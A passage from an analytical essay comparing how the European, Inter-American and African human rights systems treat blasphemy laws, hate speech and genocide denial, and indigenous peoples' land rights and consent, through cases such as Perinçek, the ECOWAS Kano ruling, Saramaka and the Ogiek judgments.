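| *İ.A. v. Turkey* (2005) | A novel stating that Muhammad did not forbid sex with corpses or animals | Two years in prison, commuted to a fine of about $16 | No violation, 4–3 |
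| *E.S. v. Austria* (2018) | A seminar speaker's suggestion that Muhammad was a paedophile | Fine of €480 | No violation, unanimous |
| *Tagiyev and Huseynov v. Azerbaijan* (2019) | An article calling Muhammad a "frightful creature" compared with Jesus | Three and four years in prison; both men served over a year | Violation, unanimous |
| *Rabczewska v. Poland* (2022) | A pop singer's remark that the Bible's authors drank wine and smoked cannabis | Fine of about €1,160 | Violation, 6–1 |

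*Wingrove* and *İ.A.* follow *Otto-Preminger* closely. In *Wingrove*, the Court said that states have a wider margin to restrict attacks on intimate religious convictions than to restrict political speech. It accepted England's blasphemy law even though it protected only Christianity. (Parliament abolished the offence in 2008.) By *İ.A.*, the approach had lost much of its support among the judges, and the three dissenters thought that *Otto-Preminger* and *Wingrove* put too much weight on conformity of thought and that it might be time to reconsider them.

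The results since 2018 are harder to reconcile. E.S. gave seminars on Islam at an institute of Austria's right-wing Freedom Party. She referred to the tradition that Muhammad married Aisha when she was six, and asked what one should call it if not paedophilia. The Austrian courts convicted her under the provision they had applied to *Das Liebeskonzil*. They reasoned that she had accused Muhammad of a general sexual preference for children, although the marriage lasted until Aisha was an adult. The European Court agreed that her claim lacked a sufficient factual basis and could threaten religious peace.

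Dorota Rabczewska, who performs as Doda, told an interviewer that she found dinosaurs more convincing than the Bible, and made her remark about the people who wrote it. Her remark had no more factual basis than E.S.'s and contributed less to any public debate. Yet she won, because the Polish courts had not properly weighed her freedom of expression or shown that her words were likely to incite religious intolerance. Only Judge Wojtyczek dissented, as he also did in *Fedotova*.

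The severity of the penalty helps explain the ruling against Azerbaijan, which had imprisoned a writer and his editor, but it does not explain why the Court allowed Austria to fine E.S. €480 and did not allow Poland to fine Rabczewska about €1,160. In *Sekmadienis Ltd. v. Lithuania*, nine months before *E.S.*, the Court had unanimously ruled against a fine of about €580 for clothing advertisements that featured Jesus and Mary.

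A better explanation is the quality of the national judgments. The Austrian courts had examined the context of E.S.'s statements in detail. The Azerbaijani courts had largely adopted an expert report without making their own assessment, and the Polish courts had not properly weighed the competing rights. Reviewing national judges' reasoning is a coherent method for an international court, but the same insult can then be punishable or protected depending on how well a judge explains the conviction.

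The Court has also changed its attitude to religious majorities without saying so. In *Otto-Preminger*, the large Catholic majority in Tyrol counted in favour of the ban. In *Sekmadienis*, Lithuania pointed to its Christian majority, and the Court answered that a minority's use of its rights cannot depend on the majority's acceptance. It later said the same to Russia in *Fedotova*. *Otto-Preminger* is still good law, and the Court relied on it in *E.S.* The Court has therefore reached varying outcomes under a formula that has been fairly stable since 1994.

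### Kano's blasphemy laws

Neither the African Commission nor the African Court appears to have decided a case on a blasphemy law. The main decision under the African Charter comes from the Community Court of Justice of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), a subregional court that applies the Charter but is not part of the African Union's system. The ECOWAS court was a practical choice for a case against Nigeria because people can sue there without first going through the national courts, and because Nigeria has never made the declaration that would let individuals and NGOs take it to the African Court.

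A Nigerian NGO, Expression Now Human Rights Initiative, brought the case in 2023. The fullest account is *Violation of Individual’s Freedom of Expression Affects Society as a Whole* by Media Rights Agenda, the press freedom group that won the 1998 Commission case on newspaper bans. Expression Now cited Yahaya Sharif-Aminu, whom a sharia court in Kano sentenced to death over WhatsApp messages, and Mubarak Bala, an atheist who received 24 years for Facebook posts. It also listed people whom mobs had killed over alleged blasphemy, including Deborah Yakubu Samuel, a student in Sokoto.

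On 9 April 2025 the ECOWAS Court unanimously held that two provisions of Kano State law violated Article 9(2) of the African Charter, on expressing and disseminating opinions, and Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. They failed for different reasons:

- Section 210 of the Penal Code punishes contempt of religion when it is "likely to lead to a breach of peace". The judges found these words too vague, because they leave the police to decide what the offence covers.
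- Section 382(b) of the Sharia Penal Code prescribes death for insulting Muhammad. The judges found the penalty disproportionate, since blasphemy offends religious feelings but does no physical harm.

A summary by Global Freedom of Expression (2025), a Columbia University project, describes the ruling as a holding that Nigeria's blasphemy laws violate freedom of expression. This description could mislead, because the judges did not reject blasphemy offences in principle. They accepted the prevention of disorder as a legitimate aim of both provisions, and respect for religious beliefs as a further aim of the second. They mentioned hate speech laws, with fines or, in severe cases, prison, as a less restrictive alternative. Kano might therefore be able to keep a precisely worded offence with a much lighter penalty.

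The ruling on vagueness could have wider effects than the one on the death penalty. Austria's provision covers insults "likely to arouse justified indignation", which gives a speaker little more guidance than section 210 does. The European Court did not have to decide whether the Austrian provision was too vague, because the Innsbruck cinema had argued that the Austrian courts misapplied it.

The ECOWAS Court did not decide the most serious question in the case, whether Nigeria was responsible for the mob killings. The NGO had sued in the public interest and named victims only as examples. The judges held that such a case can concern freedom of expression, which belongs to society as a whole, but not the rights to life and religious freedom, which they classed as private.

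Nigeria argued that Kano, not the federation, had made the laws, but the court held Nigeria responsible and ordered it to repeal or amend them. The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *That ECOWAS court ruling nullifying blasphemy laws in Kano* describes great controversy over the decision. On 6 October 2025 the court's registry delivered a writ of execution to the federal attorney-general, according to Media Rights Agenda's *ECOWAS Court Issues Writ of Execution Directing Federal Government to Obey Judgment*. A month earlier, the Media Foundation for West Africa had accused Nigeria, Cape Verde, The Gambia and Mauritania of defying the judgment, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Nigeria, 3 Other Countries Defying ECOWAS Court’s Decision on Blasphemy Laws*. But only Nigeria was a party to the case, so the court had not ordered the other three to do anything, and Mauritania left ECOWAS in 2000.

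Two decisions by African Union bodies would help a defendant in Kano. In *Amnesty International and Others v. Sudan* (1999), the African Commission called it fundamentally unjust to apply religious law to people outside the religion, and said everyone should be able to choose trial by a secular court. In *Konaté v. Burkina Faso* (2014), the African Court ruled out prison for defamation except in serious cases such as incitement to hatred. A lawyer could argue that insulting a prophet should not carry a heavier penalty than defaming a living person.

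### Do believers have a right not to be insulted?

In 1994, the majority of the European Court argued that some attacks on a religion can inhibit believers from holding and expressing their beliefs. This can happen, particularly to a small minority that already faces hostility, but it is hard to imagine it happening to the Catholics of Tyrol, and the judges did not find that it had.

The dissenters answered that the European Convention does not guarantee a right to protection of religious feelings. They added that freedom of religion does not imply such a right, because that freedom includes criticising other people's religious opinions. A missionary who denies that Muhammad was a prophet may offend Muslims as deeply as a satirist does.

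The other two treaties give believers no more protection from insult. Article 8 of the African Charter guarantees freedom of conscience and the free practice of religion. Article 12 of the American Convention protects the freedom to maintain, change, profess and disseminate one's beliefs. In the Chilean case, the Inter-American Commission argued that the ban also violated Article 12 because it kept viewers from a work that might have influenced their beliefs. The Inter-American Court disagreed because the ban had not stopped anyone from maintaining, changing, professing or disseminating their beliefs. By the same reasoning, a screening would not have stopped offended Catholics from doing so either.

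European practice also does not recognise a full right to protection from religious insult. In *Choudhury v. the United Kingdom* (1991), a Muslim complained that English law gave him no means of prosecuting Salman Rushdie and his publisher for blasphemy over *The Satanic Verses*. The European Commission of Human Rights rejected the complaint, holding that Article 9 did not guarantee a right to bring such proceedings. *Otto-Preminger* and the judgments that followed it allow states to punish religious insults but do not require them to.

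If believers had a right not to be insulted, a state could have a positive obligation to suppress insults, and judges would start by giving the speaker's and the believer's rights equal weight. The state has to justify each restriction if religious feelings are only an interest that it may protect. The European Court's dissenters took this second view. They accepted limits on violent and abusive attacks, but would have allowed a complete ban only for abuse that came close to denying other people's freedom of religion. Their view fits the treaty text better than the majority's and still leaves states some power to restrict insults.

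A government can also defend a ban on grounds of public order, without claiming that believers have any special right. Liddy (1993) justified the Austrian seizure this way in a partly dissenting opinion in the European Commission in *Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria*. But a public order defence gives the most protection to the believers most likely to react violently. Where mobs have killed people over alleged blasphemy, as in northern Nigeria, the state's first duty is to protect the person they threaten.

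The UN Human Rights Committee took a stricter position on blasphemy laws than any of the regional courts in its General Comment No. 34 of 2011. It considers them incompatible with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights unless they are confined to incitement to hatred. The comment is not binding, but Austria, Chile and Nigeria are parties to the Covenant.

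## Hate speech and genocide denial

Blasphemy laws protect a religion or its followers' feelings, whereas hate speech laws protect people from hostility based on their race, religion or other group membership. All three regional systems let states restrict hate speech, but their treaties set different thresholds.

| | European Convention | American Convention | African Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
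| General limits on expression | Article 10(2): restrictions "necessary in a democratic society" | Article 13(2): liability after publication, where necessary | Article 9(2): opinions "within the law"; Article 27(2): others' rights, security, morality and common interest |
| Duty to prohibit hate speech | None in the text | Article 13(5): advocacy of hatred that incites violence or similar action | None in the text; Article 28 gives individuals a duty of mutual respect |
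| Abuse-of-rights clause | Article 17 | Article 29(a) | None |

Article 13(5) of the American Convention on Human Rights covers advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to "lawless violence or to any other similar action". The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also covers incitement to discrimination and hostility. If someone urges landlords to turn away black tenants, the Covenant requires the state to prohibit it. Article 13(5) would apply only if refusing a tenant counts as an action similar to violence, which is a strained reading. The Spanish text refers to similar *illegal* action, which slightly supports that reading.

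The African Commission followed the Covenant in its 2019 Declaration of Principles on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information in Africa. Under this non-binding declaration, states should prohibit incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence, but reserve criminal penalties for the most severe cases, taking account of the speaker's intent and how likely and imminent the harm is. They should not prohibit speech that merely offends or lacks civility.

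### How an abuse-of-rights clause works

Article 17 of the European Convention, its abuse-of-rights clause, denies protection to acts aimed at destroying the rights of others. Normally, when someone challenges a speech conviction before the European Court, the government must show that the conviction had a basis in law, pursued a legitimate aim and was necessary. If the Court applies Article 17 directly, it rejects the complaint as falling outside the Convention without requiring the government to justify the conviction. In principle, the Court then gives the same answer to a speaker imprisoned for years as to one who paid a small fine.

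The French philosopher Roger Garaudy wrote a book that called the Holocaust a myth. French courts convicted him in five sets of proceedings and imposed suspended prison terms and fines totalling 170,000 francs (about €26,000). In *Garaudy v. France* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights used Article 17 to reject his complaint about the convictions for denying crimes against humanity. It reasoned that he had tried to rehabilitate the Nazi regime and had accused its victims of falsifying history. He had also been convicted of racial defamation and incitement to hatred. The Court doubted that Article 10 protected the passages behind these convictions either, but it went on to find the convictions necessary.

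Udo Pastörs, a far-right member of a German regional parliament, gave a speech there the day after Holocaust Remembrance Day in 2010. He spoke of "the so-called Holocaust" and accused other parties of imposing "Auschwitz projections" on the German people. German courts gave him an eight-month suspended sentence for defamation and violating the memory of the dead. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Pastörs v. Germany* (2019), the German courts found that he had slipped a denial of the Holocaust into an otherwise largely lawful speech.

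The judges examined whether the conviction was proportionate and found that it was, according to Law and Pluralism's case summary, *Pastörs v. Germany*. The headline of the Court's press release, *Holocaust denial is not protected by the European Convention on Human Rights* (European Court of Human Rights, 2019), wrongly suggests that they simply applied Article 17 again. UK Human Rights Blog's *Holocaust denial in a parliamentary speech* (2019) explains that limits on speech in parliament normally call for close scrutiny, but statements contrary to the Convention's democratic values deserve little or no protection.

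Both men lost, but the choice of method matters because the Court can object to an excessive sentence only under the second method, when it examines whether the conviction was necessary. The Court has not chosen between the two consistently. It applied Article 17 directly in *M'Bala M'Bala v. France* (2015), about a comedian who had given a Holocaust denier a prize on stage. In a 2022 case about a cartoon, it instead found the conviction necessary, according to Law and Pluralism's *Bonnet v. France*.

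### Perinçek v. Switzerland

Doğu Perinçek, the chairman of a small Turkish party, spoke at three public events in Switzerland in 2005. He called the Armenian genocide an "international lie" invented by imperialist powers. He did not dispute that massacres and deportations took place from 1915 onwards, but denied that they were genocide and said that Turks had been defending their homeland. A Lausanne court convicted him of denying a genocide on racist grounds. It fined him 3,000 Swiss francs, imposed a further suspended fine and ordered him to pay 1,000 francs to an Armenian association.

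In *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 10 by ten votes to seven. The Grand Chamber said it had no authority to decide whether the killings were genocide. It weighed Perinçek's freedom of expression against the right of Armenians to respect for their dignity and identity, which Article 8 protects:

- **His words.** They concerned a matter of public interest and were directed mainly at "imperialists". The Court did not regard them as a call for hatred or intolerance towards Armenians.
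- **Place and time.** Switzerland had no direct link with the events, which had happened about ninety years earlier, and there was no evidence of serious tension between Turks and Armenians there.
- **Effect on Armenians.** The Court recognised how much the question mattered to them, but did not think that the statements harmed their dignity enough to require criminal punishment.
- **Other laws.** Few states went as far as Switzerland, which punished the denial of any genocide even if it was unlikely to incite hatred. No international rule required this.
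- **The Swiss judgments.** The Swiss courts had not examined whether the conviction was necessary. It was also unclear whether they had punished Perinçek for disputing a legal classification or for disagreeing with prevailing opinion in Switzerland.
- **The penalty.** A criminal conviction was a serious interference, even with a modest fine.

The Court considered Article 17 together with the merits because it was not "immediately clear" that Perinçek had sought to stir up hatred. It then decided, by thirteen votes to four, that there were no grounds for applying the article.

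### A double standard?

An earlier chamber had ruled in Perinçek's favour and distinguished his case from Holocaust denial, partly because it doubted there was a general consensus that the Armenian massacres were genocide. The Grand Chamber moved away from that argument and justified punishing Holocaust denial more by what denial conveys than by the certainty of the facts. It said that in the countries its cases had come from (Austria, Belgium, France and Germany), Holocaust denial must always be seen as expressing anti-Semitism and an anti-democratic ideology. It added that states that experienced Nazi atrocities may have a special moral responsibility to distance themselves from the crimes they committed or assisted. The Court refused to presume that someone who denied the Armenian genocide in Switzerland was expressing a similar hatred of Armenians.

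The seven dissenters, including the Court's president, Dean Spielmann, regarded the Armenian genocide as a clearly established fact. They thought Perinçek had insulted a whole people by depicting Armenians as aggressors. In their view, the majority's emphasis on geography was incompatible with universal human rights, since it could protect people in Europe who deny the genocides in Rwanda and Cambodia. They also asked whether Holocaust denial would become acceptable in twenty or thirty years if the passage of time counted in a speaker's favour.

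The majority has a partial answer, because the Court reviews whether a particular penalty is necessary in a particular country. Germany's history can make a law necessary there without making it necessary in Switzerland. But the argument that denial conveys hatred depends less clearly on location, since someone who denies the Holocaust in Ireland may be just as anti-Semitic as someone who does so in Austria.

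Perinçek accepted the killings and disputed only their classification, but that cannot explain the difference either. In *Witzsch v. Germany (no. 2)* (2005), the applicant had denied only that Hitler and his party planned, initiated and organised the mass killing of Jews, and the Court relied on Article 17 to reject his complaint. Whether the perpetrators intended to destroy a people is also central to the dispute over the Armenian genocide. The dissenters are right that the Court treats the two kinds of denial differently. The majority's best defence is that Holocaust denial has a well-documented connection with Nazi movements, while the Swiss courts had produced little evidence of hatred in Perinçek's case. Even so, the descendants of Armenian victims must prove the hatred that the Court presumes in cases of Holocaust denial.

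Judge Angelika Nußberger voted with the majority but rejected its distinction. She thought any society could choose to punish genocide denial out of solidarity with the victims, even if that society had no link to the events. She objected that Swiss law did not say which genocides it covered. Laws on Holocaust denial identify the crimes concerned, but Perinçek had to rely on the courts' view of a disputed historical question. Her approach would let Switzerland pass a clearer law and prosecute the same speech again. This would largely remove the double standard but considerably restrict free debate.

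### Ingabire Victoire Umuhoza v. Rwanda

The African Court considered genocide denial in a case from Rwanda, which had itself suffered a genocide. In January 2010, the opposition leader Victoire Ingabire returned after nearly seventeen years abroad and spoke at the Kigali Genocide Memorial. She said that the memorial honoured Tutsi victims of genocide, but that Hutu victims of crimes against humanity also deserved remembrance. Rwanda's Supreme Court eventually sentenced her to fifteen years in prison for minimising the genocide, spreading rumours to incite people against the authorities, and conspiring to undermine the government through terrorism or war.

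In *Umuhoza v Rwanda* (2017), the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights accepted that Rwanda's history made laws against minimising or denying genocide legitimate. It found the laws broadly worded but clear enough, and allowed Rwanda a margin of appreciation in defining the offences. It added that statements denying or minimising the genocide fall outside the legitimate exercise of free expression and "should be prohibited by law". The African Charter has no abuse-of-rights clause, but the Court came close to creating one for this kind of speech. It also went further than the European Court in *Perinçek*, which considered only whether a state may ban such statements.

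Ingabire still won her case at the African Court. Rwanda's High Court and Supreme Court had quoted her speech differently. According to the Supreme Court, she had mentioned a genocide against the Hutu, which would have supported the charge that she believed in a "double genocide". The High Court's version, which was close to her own, referred only to crimes against humanity and war crimes. The African Court gave her the benefit of the doubt and found that she had not denied or belittled the genocide against the Tutsi.

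The African Court also refused to let context override clear words, because people could not speak freely if they risked prison for meanings others read into their plain statements. The German courts had relied heavily on context to interpret Pastörs's phrase "Auschwitz projections". The approaches are compatible if his meaning was unmistakable to Germans, but the African judges seem more reluctant to punish an implied denial.

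In her other remarks, Ingabire accused President Kagame's government of tyranny and corruption. The Court held that governments must tolerate such criticism, particularly from opposition politicians, and saw no evidence that hers had caused disorder.

The Court therefore found that Rwanda had violated her freedom of expression by punishing both groups of statements. This finding covers her convictions for minimising genocide and spreading rumours, but not her conviction for conspiracy. The Court also found that Rwanda had violated her right to a defence, but it declined to repeal the laws, annul the national judgments or order her release. Rwanda had withdrawn individuals' access to the Court while her case was pending, and it did not attend the hearings.

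### The Inter-American reports

The Inter-American Court does not appear to have decided whether a state may punish a private speaker for genocide denial or for hate speech that stops short of inciting violence. Its closest judgments, *Ríos v. Venezuela* and *Perozo v. Venezuela* (both 2009), concerned senior officials who had repeatedly denounced two television stations. The Court found that these remarks had made the stations' staff more vulnerable to attack. Because both cases concern the state's responsibility for its own officials' speech, they are little help in determining how far it may restrict speech by others.

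The detailed guidance comes from two non-binding reports of the Inter-American Commission. In a 2009 report on freedom of expression, the Commission's special rapporteur said that to punish incitement, a state needs strong evidence that the speaker intended violence and had a real possibility of causing it. In a 2015 report on violence against LGBTI people, the Commission said that Article 13(5) can cover hatred based on sexual orientation or gender identity, although the article lists neither.

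A separate treaty, the Inter-American Convention against Racism of 2013, requires its parties to act against material that condones, justifies or defends genocide. Few states have ratified it, and it does not mention denial.

### Liability for other people's posts

In *Sanchez v. France* (2023), the European Court considered whether a politician could be held responsible for hateful comments that others had posted on his Facebook page. Julien Sanchez was a candidate for the far-right National Front, and his page was public. In October 2011, two users responded to one of his posts with comments that linked Muslims in Nîmes to drug dealing and prostitution. Sanchez asked users to watch what they wrote but did not delete the comments. One user removed his comment within a day, but other comments stayed online for about six weeks. French courts convicted Sanchez and both users of inciting hatred,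 and fined Sanchez €3,000.

The Grand Chamber found no violation, by thirteen votes to four. It emphasised that Sanchez was an experienced politician who had chosen to make the page public during an election campaign and knew about the comments. The judgment allows France to hold such a person responsible but does not require every state to do so. It also does not settle what an ordinary user must do about comments on a private page.

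Later rulings have gone in the same direction. In *Lenis v. Greece* (2023), the Court used Article 17 to reject a complaint from a bishop who, while parliament was debating civil unions for same-sex couples, had written that people should spit on homosexuals. In *Minasyan and Others v. Armenia* (2025), it ruled that Armenia had failed to protect people whom a newspaper had blacklisted. The newspaper had accused them of promoting homosexuality and urged readers to shun them, and the Armenian courts had rejected their claims. The European Convention contains no express duty to prohibit hate speech, but the Court has derived one from the rights to private life and equality.

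### A denial and a slur

Suppose a man posts that the Holocaust never happened, without mentioning violence. If Germany fined him, the European Court would almost certainly reject his complaint, either under Article 17 or because the fine was necessary. The outcome would be slightly less certain in a state without a comparable history, since *Perinçek* leaves open how much a state's history matters.

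In the Americas, Article 13(5) would not require a state to punish his post, because the post does not incite violence. A state could defend a penalty under Article 13(2) as protecting the rights of Holocaust survivors and their families, but no judgment has settled whether that argument would succeed. The African Court's statement about denial concerned countries with a history of genocide, so Rwanda could punish the man if he denied the genocide against the Tutsi there, subject to proportionality. A Ghanaian prosecution for Holocaust denial would raise a new question.

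Suppose he posts a slur against his Roma neighbours, again without calling for violence. In Europe, the state could probably impose a modest fine if its courts examined the context properly. In *Vejdeland v. Sweden* (2012), the Court upheld convictions over leaflets that blamed gay men for the spread of HIV but did not call for violence. It is less clear whether the state would have to act. Under *Aksu v. Turkey* (2012), stereotyping an ethnic group affects its members' private life only when it reaches a certain level, and one slur may not reach it.

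Under the American Convention, the slur does not meet the threshold in Article 13(5). The neighbours might still obtain damages under a national law that satisfies Article 13(2), though the state would struggle to justify a prison sentence. The African Commission's declaration would protect the slur if it was only offensive, but not if it incited discrimination or hostility. Even then, the state should prosecute only in a severe case. The duty of mutual respect in Article 28 of the African Charter adds no ground for punishing the speaker.

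## Indigenous peoples' land and consent

On marriage and gender recognition, the Inter-American Court demanded more than the European Court, and the African bodies had hardly ruled. On indigenous land, the Inter-American and African systems agree that a people can own its ancestral land collectively without a title deed, and that the state must consult that people before letting others exploit the land. The European Court has adopted neither rule, though it has had fewer chances to do so than its record suggests.

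The treaties' property articles do not explain the split, because none of them mentions indigenous peoples. Article 21 of the American Convention gives everyone the right to "the use and enjoyment of his property". Article 14 of the African Charter guarantees the right to property, and the First Protocol to the European Convention protects every person's "possessions".

### How communal land became property

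The Awas Tingni, a community of more than 600 people on Nicaragua's Atlantic coast, live by farming, hunting, fishing and gathering. They had no title deed to their forest. In March 1996 the government gave a logging company, SOLCARSA, a 30-year concession over about 62,000 hectares, which officials regarded as state land. The community had already gone to court to stop the concession, but the judges dismissed its claim as late because its leaders had known of the plan for more than thirty days.

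In *Mayagna (Sumo) Awas Tingni Community v. Nicaragua* (2001), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights interpreted Article 21 as covering communal ownership. It gave three main reasons:

- The drafters of the Convention had replaced the words "private property" with "his property".
- Terms in a human rights treaty have their own meaning, independent of domestic law, and that meaning evolves.
- Article 29(b) forbids any reading of the Convention that restricts a right recognised by a state's own law, and Nicaragua's Constitution recognised communal property.

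The drafting history is the weakest of these reasons because, as the judgment itself records, the delegates were arguing about whether to protect property at all and how far to subordinate it to social needs, not about indigenous peoples. Article 29(b) is a much better reason, at least for a country like Nicaragua.

The Court added that, under indigenous customary law, possession of the land should be enough to obtain official recognition. It gave Nicaragua 15 months to mark out the community's territory and grant title. Until then, the state could not do anything that could affect the land's value or use, or tolerate such acts by others. Nicaragua did not hand over the title until 2008.

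Suriname was a harder case because its law did not recognise communal ownership. The Saramaka descend from Africans who escaped slavery and are not indigenous to the region, but in *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007) the Inter-American Court of Human Rights gave them the same protection as indigenous peoples. It called them a tribal people with a similar social, cultural and economic life. Article 29(b) also protects rights under other treaties that a state has joined. Suriname had joined the two UN covenants of 1966, which let peoples freely dispose of their natural wealth.

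Suriname objected that special land laws would discriminate against everyone else. The judges answered that treating people differently is not necessarily discriminatory when their situations differ. Suriname also said it was unclear who owned the land, but the evidence showed that clans hold it under Saramaka law and cannot remove it from the people's common territory by selling it.

### Three safeguards, and consent for large projects

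The Court held that Article 21 protects the resources a people has traditionally used and needs for its way of life. It accepted neither Suriname's claim to all the minerals and forests in Saramaka territory nor a Saramaka leader's claim to everything from the treetops to the deepest point underground. The protected resources include timber, which the Saramaka use for houses and boats and also sell, but not gold, with which they have no particular traditional relationship. Gold mining still affects their rights because it damages the waterways they depend on.

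These rights have limits. A state can restrict them by law if the restriction is necessary, proportionate and serves a legitimate aim, and if it does not deny the group's survival as a people. Before granting a logging or mining concession, the state must provide three safeguards:

- **Consultation.** It must begin early, follow the people's own customs, and aim in good faith at an agreement.
- **Benefit sharing.** The people must receive a reasonable share of what the project earns.
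- **Prior impact assessment.** Independent experts, supervised by the state, must study the environmental and social effects.

Suriname had provided none of them. Between 1997 and 2004 it issued at least four logging concessions and several for small-scale gold mining. A district commissioner testified that officials consulted the Saramaka only if the area contained sacred sites, cemeteries or farm plots. The loggers' badly built bridges blocked creeks, which flooded the forest and cut off drinking water.

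For large projects, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights required free, prior and informed consent, meaning that a people agrees without coercion, beforehand and with adequate information. But it described the threshold for requiring consent in different ways. Paragraph 134 of the judgment refers to large-scale projects with a major impact within the territory, and paragraph 137 to a profound impact on property rights over "a large part" of it. *Case of the Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2008), which interprets that judgment, refers to large-scale projects that could affect the integrity of the people's lands and resources. A mine that occupied a tenth of the territory but poisoned its main river would threaten the integrity of the land, but it is debatable whether it would affect rights over a large part of the territory.

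### Later American cases

*Kichwa Indigenous People of Sarayaku v. Ecuador* (2012) concerned an oil contract that Ecuador signed in 1996 without consulting the Sarayaku. The oil company later left about 1,400 kilograms of explosives in their territory. The Court ruled that the state must carry out the consultation itself and cannot delegate it to the oil company. Because there had been no proper consultation, the judges could rule against Ecuador without deciding whether the project also needed consent.

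In *Lhaka Honhat v. Argentina* (2020), the intruders were cattle-raising settler families, many of them poor, rather than a company. The Court gave Argentina six years to grant 132 indigenous communities a single title to 400,000 hectares in Salta province. It also told the government to move the settlers, by agreement if possible, and to respect their rights while doing so. The Court found separate violations of the rights to a healthy environment, food, water and cultural identity, but only by the president's casting vote after the judges split three to three, with Judges Vio Grossi and Sierra Porto among those against. This part of the ruling therefore has less authority than the rule on communal property.

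In March 2025, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights announced its ruling that Ecuador had violated the rights of the Tagaeri and Taromenane, two peoples who avoid all contact with outsiders. According to the court's *For the First Time, the I/A Court H.R. Rules on the Scope* (2025), these included their rights to collective property, self-determination and health. Ecuador had created a zone for them in 1999 where it prohibited oil extraction. International IDEA's *Ecuador declared responsible for rights violations against Indigenous Peoples in voluntary isolation* (2025) reports that officials marked out the zone late and inaccurately, and that oil drilling sites spread in prohibited areas. The state also failed to prevent violent attacks on the two peoples, according to Mongabay's *Ecuador must improve conditions for uncontacted Indigenous communities, human rights court rules* (2025).

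Officials cannot consult the Tagaeri without making the contact that the Tagaeri refuse, and contact can bring disease and violence. The Court instead relied partly on the precautionary principle, which requires a state to prevent serious or irreversible harm even if it is scientifically uncertain that the harm will occur (discussed in Auz (2025), *The Justiciability of the Precautionary Principle*). The Court ordered that any expansion or renewal of oil operations must not affect isolated peoples, according to Inside Climate News' *Landmark Ruling on Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples' Rights Strikes at Oil Industry*. In practice, their isolation counts as a standing refusal. But the Court did not accept isolation as an excuse for neglect. The judges said that respect for non-contact "doesn't mean abandoning this population to its fate", as quoted in Environmental Health News' *Ecuador must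 expand protections for isolated Indigenous groups after court ruling*.

### Peoples' rights under the African Charter

African bodies did not have to stretch an individual right so far, because Articles 19 to 24 of the Charter give rights to peoples:

- equality with other peoples (Article 19)
- existence and self-determination (20)
- free disposal of their wealth and natural resources, with recovery of property and compensation if someone plunders them (21)
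- economic, social and cultural development (22)
- peace and security (23)
- a satisfactory environment (24)

The Charter does not define "people". In its 2017 judgment on the Ogiek, the African Court held that the word can refer to an ethnic group within a state, and not only to the state's whole population, provided the group does not challenge the state's sovereignty or territorial integrity.

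The African Commission had already applied these articles to the Endorois, herders whom Kenya removed from the land around Lake Bogoria in the 1970s to create a game reserve. In 2009 it found that Kenya had violated their rights to property, religion, culture, natural resources and development. The Commission did not regard Kenya's talks with the Endorois as consultation, because Kenya had presented the reserve as already settled. It said, following *Saramaka*, that a project with a major impact on Endorois territory needs their free, prior and informed consent. It recommended that Kenya return the land and pay compensation and royalties.

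The Commission took a similar approach in the case of the Batwa, whom the Democratic Republic of the Congo expelled from their forest in the 1970s to extend Kahuzi-Biega National Park. In a decision published in 2024, it found that the state had violated their rights, including those to life, property, natural resources, development and a satisfactory environment. It recommended that the government give the Batwa collective title to their land and let them return. Both decisions reject the assumption that a state must remove people from land to conserve it.

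### The Ogiek judgments and Kenya's response

In 2009 Kenya's forest service gave the Ogiek, who live in the Mau Forest, 30 days to leave. The African Commission referred their case to the African Court, which found in 2017 that Kenya had violated their rights to property, religion, culture, natural resources and development, and had discriminated against them. Kenya had argued that it needed to remove them to protect the forest. The judges saw no evidence that the Ogiek had destroyed it, according to The Standard's *Nine years after historic court win, Ogiek are still fighting*.

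A second judgment in June 2022 ordered Kenya to pay 57.85 million shillings for material loss and 100 million for moral harm, about $1.2 million in total. Kenya also had to grant the Ogiek collective title and consult them about development, conservation and investment projects on their land. Where companies or settlers already held leases or concessions, Kenya had to arrange talks about whether they could stay in return for rent, royalties or a share of the benefits. If the parties could not agree, Kenya had to compensate the occupiers and return the land to the Ogiek.

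On 4 December 2025, the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights reviewed whether Kenya had complied with the Court's judgments. *From declaratory justice to enforceable authority* (Claridge, 2026) identifies this as the Court's first compliance decision. In *African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights v. Republic of Kenya* (2025), the Court found that Kenya had paid nothing, granted no collective title, and not even begun to identify the leases and concessions on Ogiek land. Kenya had also not published the judgments, which would have cost very little.

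Kenya blamed limited funds, political change and Ogiek groups with competing claims. Its National Land Commission had proposed requiring the Ogiek to get permits for activities such as beekeeping and religious ceremonies. The African Commission told the Court that armed guards had evicted more than 700 Ogiek in November 2023, and Kenya did not rebut this. The judges unanimously ordered Kenya to comply immediately and report again within six months.

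The Court called Kenya's compliance with the 2017 judgment "partial", so ESCR-Net slightly exaggerates in saying that Kenya had implemented no part of either judgment. But the steps the Court acknowledged, such as counting the Ogiek separately in the 2019 census, gave them no land.

### Is consent a veto?

States must consult a people about every project on its land, however small. For a few small-scale gold concessions, *Saramaka* requires consultation, benefit sharing and an impact assessment, but not consent. States and lawyers disagree about what happens when a project is large enough to require consent and the people refuse.

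Many governments treat consent as the goal of consultation. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) gives them some support, because Article 32 requires states to consult "in order to obtain" consent but does not clearly prohibit a project if they fail to get it. James Anaya, then the UN special rapporteur on indigenous peoples, argued in 2009 against framing the matter as a veto. He proposed a strong presumption that a project with a significant direct impact should not proceed without consent, and said that in some situations the presumption could become a prohibition.

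*Saramaka* goes further than the Declaration. It requires the state to obtain consent for large projects, and its order refers to the right to "give or withhold" that consent. If a state could proceed after a refusal, the duty to obtain consent would add almost nothing to the duty to consult, which already requires the state to aim at agreement. As worded, the judgment therefore gives the Saramaka a veto over projects above the threshold.

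The precedent for requiring consent is weaker than the wording suggests, because no large-scale mine existed in Saramaka territory and Suriname lost for failing to provide even the three basic safeguards. *Sarayaku* did not test the rule either. In Africa, *Endorois* states the rule just as clearly, but it is a commission decision, not a court judgment. ESCR-Net describes the 2022 Ogiek judgment as also requiring respect for consent, but the orders that the Court repeated in 2025 mention only consultation. Binding judgments in the two systems thus agree on communal land and consultation, but the systems' agreement on consent has a weaker basis.

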